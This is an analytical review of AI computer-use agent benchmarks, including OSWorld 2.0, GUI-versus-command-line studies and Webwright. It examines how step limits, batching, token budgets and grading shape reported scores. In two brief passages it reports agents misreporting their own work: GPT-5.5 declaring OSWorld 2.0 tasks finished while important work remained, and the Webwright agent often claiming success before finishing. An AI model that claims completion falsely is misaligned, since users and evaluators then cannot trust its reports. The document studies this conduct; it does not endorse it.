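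A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first. AISI compared the time people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. The token count grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, with considerable variation. At a power of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens.

A task's difficulty for humans predicts token use much less well among tasks of similar length. On SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens that agents used. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths and AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens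 on each task. But an evaluator can't use human time to set a precise budget for a particular task.

The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures progress on cybersecurity tasks by the 80% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes with 80% probability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

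The direction is plausible, but both figures are uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so a horizon of 14 hours extrapolates beyond every task AISI tested. It defends the lower budget as a way to keep results comparable over time. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI said in May 2026 it could no longer calculate their horizons.

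## OSWorld 2.0 and what counts as one step

The best-known benchmarks for screen agents still limit steps rather than tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps per task when each response could contain only one action and 103 when it could contain several. The limit was 500 steps in both cases, but it allowed far more actions in the second.

### Tasks that take people more than an hour

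The tasks in the first OSWorld take people a median of about two minutes and agents about 30 steps. The best agents now solve more than 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced 108 harder tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads a PDF guide, fills in an old-fashioned web form, picks the right amounts out of cluttered receipts and matches them with emails and bank charges. It also needs an employee number that appears only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. It also has to ask the user, played by another model, to clear up one inconsistency. The email, banking and expense sites are among 31 websites that the researchers built and host, so the sites can be reset before each run and inspected afterwards.

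Tasks have an average of 27.25 weighted checkpoints, which are checked after the run by a program or, for about 12% of the total score, by a model. The partial score is the share of the checkpoint weight that the agent earned, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent with an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have an average partial score of 97.5% but complete only about half of the tasks. Because the checks cover only the final state, a run that the scaffold stops at the limit can still earn a partial score for the work done so far.

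### One action or several per response

Yuan and colleagues ran the agents with a 500-step limit, mostly at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 always batches its actions, while the Claude models do so only if the researchers switch on a batch tool. All figures below except those in the first two columns are averages per task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost |
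|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 481.8 | 224,000 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | 597.1 | 150,000 | $33.6 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95.2 | 149.8 | 37,100 | $25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | 259,500 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 | 150,500 | $35.8 |
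| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253.3 | 253.3 | 185,900 | $22.3 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 326.7 | 326.7 | 70,800 | $2.4 |
| Kimi 2.6, single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179.3 | 179.3 | 63,000 | $6.6 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 173.5 | 173.5 | 28,900 | $3.8 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 actions per step. At that rate, it could take about 2,340 actions in 500 steps, compared with 500 for an agent that issues one at a time. GPT-5.5 also batched actions but averaged 1.6 per step, so the same limit would allow it about 790.

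Counting actions instead of steps doesn't solve the problem, because batching also changed how many actions the models took. Opus 4.8 took 2.5 times as many with batching as without, and Opus 4.7 almost twice as many. This may be because a model can add a wait or keystroke to a batch without needing a separate response for it. The paper's abstract uses Opus 4.7's average of 318 tool calls to show how long the tasks are, but that figure comes from its single-action run. The same model averaged 597 with batching, and GPT-5.5 averaged 150.

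It is less clear whether batching helped the models succeed. Opus 4.8 completed about two more tasks with batching, and Opus 4.7 completed four or five more, but chance could account for either gain. The partial score rose by 5.5 points for Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for Opus 4.7.

A later rerun suggests how much such scores can vary. In *Pack Light, CarryOn*, Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026) ran Opus 4.7 again with a limit of 500 steps and got a partial score of 43.9%, about five points below the official single-action result. That gap is almost as large as the gain Opus 4.8 made with batching, though differences in settings or task version may explain part of it.

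Batching cut the number of steps that Opus 4.8 took by 46% but the cost by only 5%, probably because the results of the extra actions still entered the conversation.

Yuan and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the most token-efficient agent by a wide margin, but they count only output tokens. In the rerun by Lu and colleagues, Opus 4.7 processed 40.1 million tokens per task. Only about 150,000 of these, less than half a percent, were output, and almost all the rest were history that it reread. GPT-5.5 wrote a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7 with batching but cost three quarters as much. Per completed task, GPT-5.5 cost about $196, Opus 4.7 with batching $185 and Opus 4.8 with batching $351.

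### Results at 150, 300 and 500 steps

The official results also include scores at limits of 150 and 300 steps. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the partial scores and adds those of Navigator n2, Yutori's own agent.

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2, batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
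| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3, single | 8.2% | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6, single | 7.1% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.7, but at 500 steps the two were level. Batching several actions into one step explains only part of GPT-5.5's early lead. At its average number of actions per step, GPT-5.5 could take about 240 actions in 150 steps. Opus 4.7 could take 300 actions in 300 steps, yet it scored seven points lower than GPT-5.5 did at 150 steps. GPT-5.5 also did much more of its work through code and files than by clicking, and working through code and files can take fewer actions.

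GPT-5.5 completed 13% to 14% of the tasks at all three limits. It rarely needed more steps, because it usually ended the run itself. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the recorded runs of four models, and people checked the labels. According to the labels, a step or time limit seriously constrained only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, compared with 26 of Opus 4.7's. But in 83% of its runs, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the task finished while important work remained.

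A step limit can also constrain an agent that takes several actions per step. Navigator n2, which batches its actions this way, gained 16.5 points between 150 and 300 steps, almost as much as Opus 4.7 did with single actions.

Allowing more steps may not be enough for agents to complete the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The step limit is unlikely to explain this for GPT-5.5, which almost never came near it. Yuan and colleagues found that agents often lost track of details they had read early on, missed messages that arrived during the task and submitted work without checking it.

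### When the screen changes during a batch

A screen agent chooses where to click from its latest screenshot, so the click can miss if the screen has changed since then. In one task, the agent has to book a hotel room while a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. The agent correctly finds the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

This can happen with a single action, because the model takes time to think. In a talk that Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) summarizes, Mengqi Yuan compared the way current agents work to "a human closing their eyes to think, then opening them to act." In a batch, the delay is longer for every action after the first. The scaffold on OSWorld 2.0 pauses for three seconds after each action, so if the pause also applies within a batch, the fifth action comes at least 12 seconds after the first. The model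 can't react to anything that happens in between.

Ordinary software can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent sends a batch that opens a spreadsheet, clicks a cell, types an amount and saves the file. If a dialog first appears offering to recover an older version of the document, the click and the typing go to that dialog instead, and the agent finds out only after the whole batch has run. A batch is much safer when later actions don't depend on the results of earlier ones, such as when the agent fills in several fields of a form that is already open.

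On the other hand, Yuan and colleagues point out that every additional response gives the screen another chance to change while the model is thinking. An agent that batches actions has fewer of these long gaps, but it takes more actions based on each screenshot. It is hard to tell from the overall scores which effect is larger, because only six of the 108 tasks have a constantly changing screen. Failing all six completely would lower an agent's score by at most 5.6 points.

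### Unnecessary steps and slow steps

The clearest benefit of batching is probably speed. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 tasks from the first OSWorld. Agent S2 calls a large model to plan each step and again to judge whether the step worked. These calls took 75% to 94% of the total time, while carrying out the actions took about 1% to 2%. The agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds.

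Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had a longer history to reread each time.

On OSWorld 2.0, batching reduced Opus 4.8's responses by about 87 per task but added about 290 actions. With a three-second pause for each action, the extra actions add almost 15 minutes, so batching would save time only if a response takes more than about ten seconds. That seems likely at the highest reasoning effort, and a shorter pause would increase the saving.

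Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out by hand how a person would complete each of the 369 tasks in the first OSWorld, and compared 16 agents with these reference solutions. The leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. A weighted efficiency score combines this with the success rate. For successful runs, it can be written as

E = (1/n) · Σₖ uₖ · hₖ/Cₖ,

where n is the number of tasks, uₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, hₖ is the number of steps in the human reference and Cₖ is the number the agent took. A success in 20 steps on a task that needs ten counts as half a success. The best agent solved 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the paper's strictest metric. On average, each success therefore counted for about 0.41, as if it had taken 2.4 times the reference length.

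Like the area under a success curve, the score combines speed with success. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks in twice as many steps as a person scores 30%, and so does one that solves 30% of them in the same number of steps as a person. Steps have to be defined the same way for the person and the agent. If 12 clicks count as 12 steps for the person but as three steps for an agent that sends them in batches of four, the agent's success would count four times over.

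The number of steps can also depend on what the agent sees. When Abhyankar and colleagues added a text outline of the screen to the screenshots, the agent's step count fell from 49 to 17 on an image-editing task but rose from 21 to the limit of 50 on a word-processing task. They tried only one task per application, so these differences may be partly due to chance. Producing the outline took 3 to 26 seconds.

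A human reference doesn't show which of the agent's steps were unnecessary. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses models to judge whether the agent reached each one. Evaluators can then find actions that served no subgoal and tell them apart from clicks that missed their target.

The other way to speed up late steps is to shorten the history. Lu and colleagues replaced older parts of the conversation with short records of finished work, such as a saved presentation that the agent can reopen. The input to Opus 4.7 then stayed at around 65,000 tokens per step, whereas in ordinary runs it eventually passed 200,000. The cost per task fell from $36.83 to $23.62, and the partial score rose from 43.9% to 49.7%. But on a subset of 40 tasks, shortening the history with a sliding window lowered the partial score from 50.3% to 37.4%.

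Lu and colleagues report that their agent, which completed 19.4% of the tasks, did better than other frontier models. But for Opus 4.8, their table gives only the single-action result, 18.5%. With batching, Opus 4.8 had completed 20.6%, and its partial score was five points higher than their agent's.

### Scores in autumn 2026

Agents have little room left to improve on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the first OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a limit of 100 steps, and the best agent system at 90.2%. Step limits made a large difference to scores when agents were weaker. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on the limit.

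Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June. Steel's *osworld 2* page, which collects published results, lists the following figures and conditions as of late November. All the figures are for the benchmark's default limit of 500 steps.

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August tasks, with changes to tasks and grading |
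| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | August tasks, offline subset, about 40 minutes per task |
| Claude Opus 5, run by Anthropic | 70.6% | not listed | average of five runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not listed | August tasks, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | August tasks, offline subset, batched, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5, run by Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | batched |
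| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August tasks |

These scores don't form a proper ranking. Yuan and colleagues warn that results are comparable only within one release of the benchmark, and the August release changed both tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google used only its offline part. Google also reported the best of three runs, which favors its model over one whose developer reports an average.

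Scores rose enough with the new release to make comparisons across releases misleading. According to Vellum, an AI software company, Anthropic's September results on the August tasks gave Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4%, nearly five points more than in July. Fable 5 went from 66.1% to 72.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, which is 7.3 points above Opus 5's July score but only 2.5 points above its score on the same release.

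Agents with similar partial scores can also differ widely in how often they complete tasks. Simular Sai's partial score is within five points of Fable 5.1's, but Sai completes far fewer tasks. Anthropic reports a completion rate of 41.7% for Fable 5.1, while Snorkel AI puts it above 45% in its summary of a talk given less than a day after the model's release. According to the same summary, Fable 5.1 scored zero on some tasks because its safeguards intervened, so neither the step limit nor the interface caused those failures.

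Published results still often leave out how many actions an agent could take in each step. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks completed at 500 steps but lists the action mode in its data export. Yutori's results table has a column for the action mode, but it is blank for the five highest-scoring models. For those models, a limit of 500 steps could have allowed 500 actions or more than 2,000.

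## Desktop and phone tasks done by screen and by command

On OSWorld 2.0, agents could mix clicking with code, so their scores don't show how well either works alone. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) tested them separately, giving screen agents and command agents the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and checkers. The best screen agent solved 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%. But in a phone study from the same month, every command agent did much better than every screen agent on 45 new tasks. The results differ mainly because of the choice of tasks and what the command agents could do.

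### Commands that someone has to write first

The desktop tasks include renaming audio tracks, building 3D models and filling in spreadsheets. Most come from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection with checkers that read each application's files and settings. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, without naming menus or buttons. They also removed tasks that suited only one interface and added others to balance the set.

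Most importantly, command agents had to make every change through prepared commands, not by writing scripts or editing files and databases. If no command could do the job, they had to declare the task infeasible. Screen agents similarly couldn't open a terminal or scripting console, even by clicking on it. Both rules were instructions in the prompt.

*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes the project that produced the commands. A developer or coding agent first finds out how an application stores its data and which of its functions a program can call, then writes commands for ordinary operations, such as adding a layer or moving a video clip. The real application still does the rendering and exporting. Yang, Fan and Huang argue that if a program can check a finished file, a program can often build it too. They accept that an agent may still need the screen when an application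 hides its state or when only the pixels show the result.

In practice, the commands fell well short of this. Zhou and colleagues compared them with every check in the benchmark's checkers and found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6%. This figure, the command coverage, counts checks rather than tasks, and some checks matter for many more tasks than others. It also excludes commands that work only in some cases. The success rate could therefore be higher than 37.6%.

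### The same model through both interfaces

The headline comparison understates the gap, because the best screen agent used GPT-5.4 and the best command agent used the newer GPT-5.5. Three models used both interfaces. The last two columns show the average time per task divided by the success rate.

| Model | Solved, screen | Solved, commands | Seconds per task, screen | Seconds per task, commands | Seconds per solved task, screen | Seconds per solved task, commands |
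|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 | 254 | 771 | 1,047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 | 209 | 500 | 828 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 | 249 | 620 | 1,024 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 | not tested | 390 |

With the same model, screen agents solved about twice as many tasks as command agents. The command agents took less time per task but more time per solved task. Some of their speed may come from giving up early, since declaring a task infeasible ends the run at once. The command agents also ran in different scaffolds, Codex or Claude Code, so the interface may not explain the whole gap.

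The command agents' results also varied more between kinds of task. GPT-5.5 solved all the tasks in a game editor by command but only 9.8% of those in a graphics debugger. GPT-5.4, working by screen, solved between 42.9% and 88.2% of the tasks in each of the twelve categories.

Zhou and colleagues mention a step limit but don't give its size. Wei and colleagues don't state theirs either, though it must have been at least 74, because one of their agents averaged 73.6 steps. Clock time is a poor substitute for step counts. In OpenComputer's own comparison of interfaces, GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds per task when working by screen, and Sonnet took 622. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was slower than Sonnet, at 456 seconds against 245. The tasks overlap but aren't identical, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

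### Running out of steps and running out of commands

In one task, the agent has to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, 12 labeled shapes and two connectors. All the command agents succeeded, because they had commands for creating pages, shapes and connectors. All the screen agents failed. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe, they reached the step limit with only part of the diagram finished. By a rough count, the task takes at least 40 clicks and keyboard entries, so a higher limit might well have changed the result.

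In the second task, the agent has to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, an audio editor. All the screen agents succeeded by using the menus, while all the command agents failed. The available commands didn't reliably save the labels in the project file, where the checker looked for them, so extra steps would not have helped.

Zhou and colleagues also classified 80 failed runs for each interface. When GPT-5.5 worked by command, missing or faulty commands accounted for 93.8% of its failures. When GPT-5.4 worked by screen, 61.3% of its failures came from carrying out a procedure wrongly or incompletely and 38.7% from not finding the right control. Their classification has no separate category for runs that reached the step limit, so it is unclear how many failures resembled the one on the diagram task.

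Using the same checker for both interfaces can still favor one of them. One task asks for a sphere labeled "Planet" in FreeCAD, a 3D design program that gives each object an internal name as well as a label. An agent that adds the sphere through the menus automatically gets the internal name "Sphere", which the checker requires. The command agent made a sphere with the internal name "Planet" and failed, although the instructions didn't mention an internal name.

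### What the repaired commands achieved

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the command set to estimate how much the missing commands mattered. The model compared every check with the code of the existing commands, fixed or added commands where none worked reliably, and tested them with the real checkers. Coverage rose from 37.6% to 100%. GPT-5.5 then solved 69.3% of the tasks by command, up from 48.2%, and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

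The percentages work out to 93 additional tasks. About 64 of them involved audio, graphics debugging, or programs for notes and references. On web tasks, the success rate stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen. It fell by about three tasks on documents and two on spreadsheets, which could easily be chance.

Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound because GPT-5.5 could read the checkers while it repaired the commands. A developer who prepares commands for Audacity doesn't know which settings and project entries a future test will inspect, so ordinary improvements would miss some of them and probably raise the success rate by less. The screen agents got no comparable help from the checkers. The result is good evidence that missing commands held GPT-5.5 back, but it doesn't show that command agents are better than screen agents.

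GPT-5.5 still failed 30.7% of the tasks when working commands existed for every check. A stronger model could probably do better with the same commands, so GPT-5.5's score isn't a strict upper limit.

Agents can also get around missing commands by writing their own programs. Wei and colleagues allowed this on 343 tasks in 14 applications that they considered suitable for both interfaces. Sonnet 4.6 could use the prepared commands, the shell and Python, and solved 67.2% of the tasks in an average of 141 seconds. Working by screen, it solved 73.0% in an average of 622 seconds. The gap between the interfaces was about 6 points, compared with 24 for the same model under Zhou and colleagues' restriction. Being able to write programs probably explains much of the difference, although the applications and the wording of the tasks also changed.

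### Written procedures save time

Screen agents often spend time searching for the right menu. To see whether directions would help, Zhou and colleagues added written procedures to 176 tasks and reran GPT-5.4 on them. One task is to add three audio tracks with given names, and its written procedure covers which menu adds a track, where to click to rename it and how to save the project.

| | Without procedures | With procedures |
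|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Average share of checks passed | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Average time | 397 seconds | 315 seconds |

The procedures cut the average time by about a fifth but raised the success rate by the equivalent of only one task. GPT-5.4 still had to find and click the right controls, keep track of what it had done and complete a long series of actions.

The result also suggests that the step limit wasn't the main cause of failure on these tasks. If the limit had stopped many runs shortly before they finished, the shorter procedures should have let more than one of them succeed. This evidence is only indirect, because most of the time saved may have come from runs that would have succeeded anyway.

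### Phone tasks that favor commands

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested command agents on Android phones. The agents used the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives a computer access to a phone's command line. They couldn't look at or touch the screen, but they could do almost anything else, including writing directly to an app's database. They were therefore true shell agents, with the kind of freedom that Zhou and colleagues had ruled out.

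Gu and colleagues created 45 tasks that are hard to do through a phone's screen. Some involve changing many items at once, such as deleting every installation file in the downloads folder. Some require calculations, such as listing all expenses above the average. Others require information from several apps, such as finding out who sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. A language model proposed the tasks, and three phone users rated how realistic they were. Gu and colleagues confirmed that all 45 could be done with commands, but they don't describe checking whether all 45 could be done through the screen.

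Each agent attempted three versions of every task, with a limit of 50 steps. The last column of the table shows the mean steps per run divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Interface | Solved | Mean steps | Steps per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | commands | 68.9% | 11.0 | 16 |
| mini-swe-agent with MiniMax M2.7 | commands | 66.7% | 15.4 | 23 |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | commands | 60.7% | 5.7 | 9 |
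| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | screen | 33.3% | 19.4 | 58 |
| MAI-UI-8B | screen | 27.4% | 23.4 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | screen | 22.2% | 12.9 | 58 |

The command agents averaged 10.7 steps and the screen agents 18.6, about 1.7 times as many. These means include failed runs, so Qwen looks efficient even though it solved a third as many tasks as the MiniMax agent. The difference between the interfaces is much larger per solved task.

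Part of the difference in steps comes from the instructions. The command agents' prompts included a warning that each call used a turn and an instruction to combine related commands. An agent that listed two folders and read a settings file in one call used one step for three actions.

Small details of a command interface can also change the number of steps an agent takes. One task on an existing benchmark was to write a note that included the name "Cafe L'amour". Using ordinary shell commands, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded but took 17 steps before reporting that it had finished, many of them because the shell misread the apostrophe. It also succeeded with a special command for writing files, in seven steps.

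Agents also used up steps by getting stuck. Gu and colleagues classified failures on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. In 27.3% of the screen agents' failures, the agent repeated the same action until it reached the step limit, often 30 to 50 times in a row. In 8.9% of the command agents' failures, the agent used all its steps looking for a tool that could read images and never made the required change.

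### How the choice of tasks changes the lead

Gu and colleagues also tested agents on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, two benchmarks from research on screen agents. MobileWorld's tasks are longer and more often involve several apps. Some tasks need the camera or require the agent to understand a picture, and Gu and colleagues found no command solution for 13 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 16 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks they used. The table compares their best command agent with the best screen agent they ran, first on all tasks and then only on those that commands could solve.

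| Tasks | Opus 4.7 by command | GUI-Owl by screen | Lead of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, all 116 | 71.8% | 69.3% | 2.5 points |
| AndroidWorld, 103 solvable by command | 80.9% | 71.6% | 9.3 |
| MobileWorld, all 117 | 51.9% | 43.2% | 8.7 |
| MobileWorld, 101 solvable by command | 60.1% | 38.1% | 22.0 |
| The 45 tasks chosen to favor commands | 68.9% | 33.3% | 35.6 |

Removing 16 tasks from MobileWorld raises Opus's lead over GUI-Owl from 8.7 to 22.0 points in the same runs. Based on the percentages, GUI-Owl solved about 12 of those 16 tasks and Opus none. The choice of tasks also affects the comparison of steps. The two agents' step counts differed widely on the 45 new tasks, but on AndroidWorld Opus averaged 15.2 steps and GUI-Owl 15.5.

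The models also differ. The three screen agents used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than a frontier model such as Opus 4.7, although two of the three were specially trained for phones. On MobileWorld's public leaderboard, Opus 4.7 scores 56.4% by screen, higher than the 51.9% that Gu and colleagues measured by command. The 4.5-point gap isn't reliable because the leaderboard result comes from a different set-up, but it doesn't support the idea that a strong model does better on these tasks by command.

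The two studies' main findings can therefore both be correct. Zhou and colleagues balanced their tasks between the interfaces, limited command agents to an incomplete list of commands and used frontier models for several of their screen agents. Gu and colleagues chose tasks that favor commands, allowed almost any command and mostly compared large models using commands with small models using the screen. All three differences favor commands more in the second study than in the first. Neither study varied them one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

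### Short and long tasks in MCPWorld

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared interfaces on tasks of different lengths. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now a fairly old model, on 201 desktop tasks in ten applications, with a time limit of 300 seconds per run. One version of the agent used the screen, one used a fixed list of MCP operations, and a hybrid could use both. The paper calls the screen version "GUI-Only", but it could also run shell commands.

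| Steps a person needs on the screen | Tasks | Screen and shell | Fixed tools | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All | 201 | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The fixed-tool agent did much worse on short tasks but slightly better on the longest ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that direct operations make an agent more robust on complex tasks. This is plausible because the tasks are grouped by the number of on-screen steps, and a task that takes a dozen clicks may need only one or two operations. But even a short task is impossible if the agent's list lacks the right operation, as with ordering a laptop on ServiceNow. Missing operations caused 48.4% of the fixed-tool agent's failures.

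But the fixed-tool agent's lead on long tasks is only two tasks out of 45, and the time limit could explain it. The limit caused 18.6% of the screen agent's failures, or about 11 tasks, and none of the fixed-tool agent's. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 were long tasks. If all 11 were long tasks that the screen agent would have solved with more time, its success rate on long tasks would have been 60% instead of 35.6%. Three more successes on long tasks would have put it ahead of the fixed-tool agent.

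The hybrid's advantage over the screen agent is larger on long tasks, at seven tasks. Time-outs caused only about one of the hybrid's failures on the whole benchmark, so some of that advantage may come from finishing within 300 seconds. The paper's text says that adding MCP operations lowered the success rate on medium tasks, but its results show a rise of two tasks.

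## Programs in place of clicks on tasks built for the screen

Zhou and colleagues barred agents from writing programs. Most screen benchmarks have no such rule, so an agent can edit a spreadsheet with a Python script without clicking a cell. Readers still tend to treat the scores as a measure of skill with a screen. When *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was first released, the best model solved 12.24% of the tasks and people solved 72.36%. Xie, Zhang and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to trouble finding the right things on the screen and not knowing how the applications work.

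### How much of OSWorld needs a screen

Epoch AI later audited the benchmark's 361 usable tasks. One researcher classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one, the agent has to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line, and in another it has to install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes one command. Another 30% are meant to be done through the screen, but terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of that work. One such task is to fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. Once the agent finds out which spreadsheet is open, a few lines of Python can do the rest.

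An agent could therefore score up to about 45% with little or no use of the screen. A rise from 40% to 60% could come entirely from better scripting. An agent that scores 80%, however, must have solved at least 64% of the tasks that Epoch AI thought needed the screen (35 of the remaining 55 percentage points).

The official results list shows which agents had a separate tool for running code. In Yutori's copy from August 2026, the leading system had one, and Claude Fable 5, in second place, did not. But an agent without a code tool can still open a terminal and type into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, running in a scaffold with no code tool, install Python packages for editing spreadsheets.

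### Coding agents on the same tasks

The blog post *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a May 2026 test of two coding agents, Codex (OpenAI) and Claude Code (Anthropic), on OSWorld-Verified. The agents ran inside the test computer and received each task instruction directly, with no special component added for operating the screen. An audit of the runs raised both agents' scores by more than 17 points, presumably because the original checkers had rejected some valid results that the agents reached in unexpected ways.

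Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, ran GPT-5.5 on the OSWorld tasks both as a shell agent that never saw the screen and as a screen agent. The same judge, also GPT-5.5, assessed both. It could inspect the test computer and passed any run that achieved what the user wanted, whatever the method. People reviewed its verdicts.

| Model and grading | Coding agent | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|
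| GPT-5.5, OSWorld's checkers | 54.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5, after the audit | 71.8% | no audited score |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OSWorld's checkers | 49.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, after the audit | 68.5% | no audited score |
| GPT-5.5, WeaveBench's judge | 79.1% | 77.3% |

Even under the original checkers, both coding agents scored above the 45% that Epoch AI's audit would suggest. Under the shared judge, the screen agent's lead of almost 25 points disappeared. The scaffold also changed between the two tests, but the audit suggests that grading accounts for much of the difference. For example, some of OSWorld's browser checks read the page in the active tab, so an agent that finds the right page with a program but leaves a different page in that tab would fail.

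The shell agent's 1.8-point lead amounts to only six or seven tasks. Li and colleagues also warn that their judge can underrate a screen agent on impossible tasks, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done. Epoch AI says these make up about 8% of the benchmark, or 29 tasks, so the result is best read as a tie.

The difference in steps is much clearer. The shell agent averaged 14.3 steps per task and the screen agent 29.0, although the two scaffolds don't count steps in exactly the same way. The gap was much larger on spreadsheet tasks (9.8 steps versus 30.3) than on browser tasks (24.2 versus 28.2).

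### Webwright's browser scripts

A web page usually has no local file for a shell agent to edit. Webwright, a scaffold from Microsoft Research, gets around this by having the agent write programs that operate a browser. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, describe a loop of about a thousand lines of code:

1. The model responds with a shell command, which may write or run a script that uses Playwright, a library for controlling browsers.
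2. The script opens a browser, carries out a series of actions, and prints text, saves screenshots or stops with an error.
3. The model reads the output, corrects or extends the script and runs it again, often in a new browser session.
4. When the model thinks it has finished, it runs a final script in an empty folder and judges the resulting logs and screenshots. If it judges the run a failure, it has to continue.

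The last rule is there because the agent often claimed success without finishing the task. The scaffold also summarizes the history every 20 steps, because long coding runs quickly exceeded the model's context window.

Lu and colleagues tested Webwright with a limit of 100 steps on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The last row of the table shows the cost per task divided by the success rate.

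| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Mean steps | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Cost per task | $2.37 | $6.09 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.73 | $7.19 |

The step limit hardly mattered here. The success rate was 82% after 50 steps, and the next 50 added three or four points. The grading is a larger concern. The model that judges the runs relies on screenshots the agent chose to save, so it could miss a mistake that happened between them.

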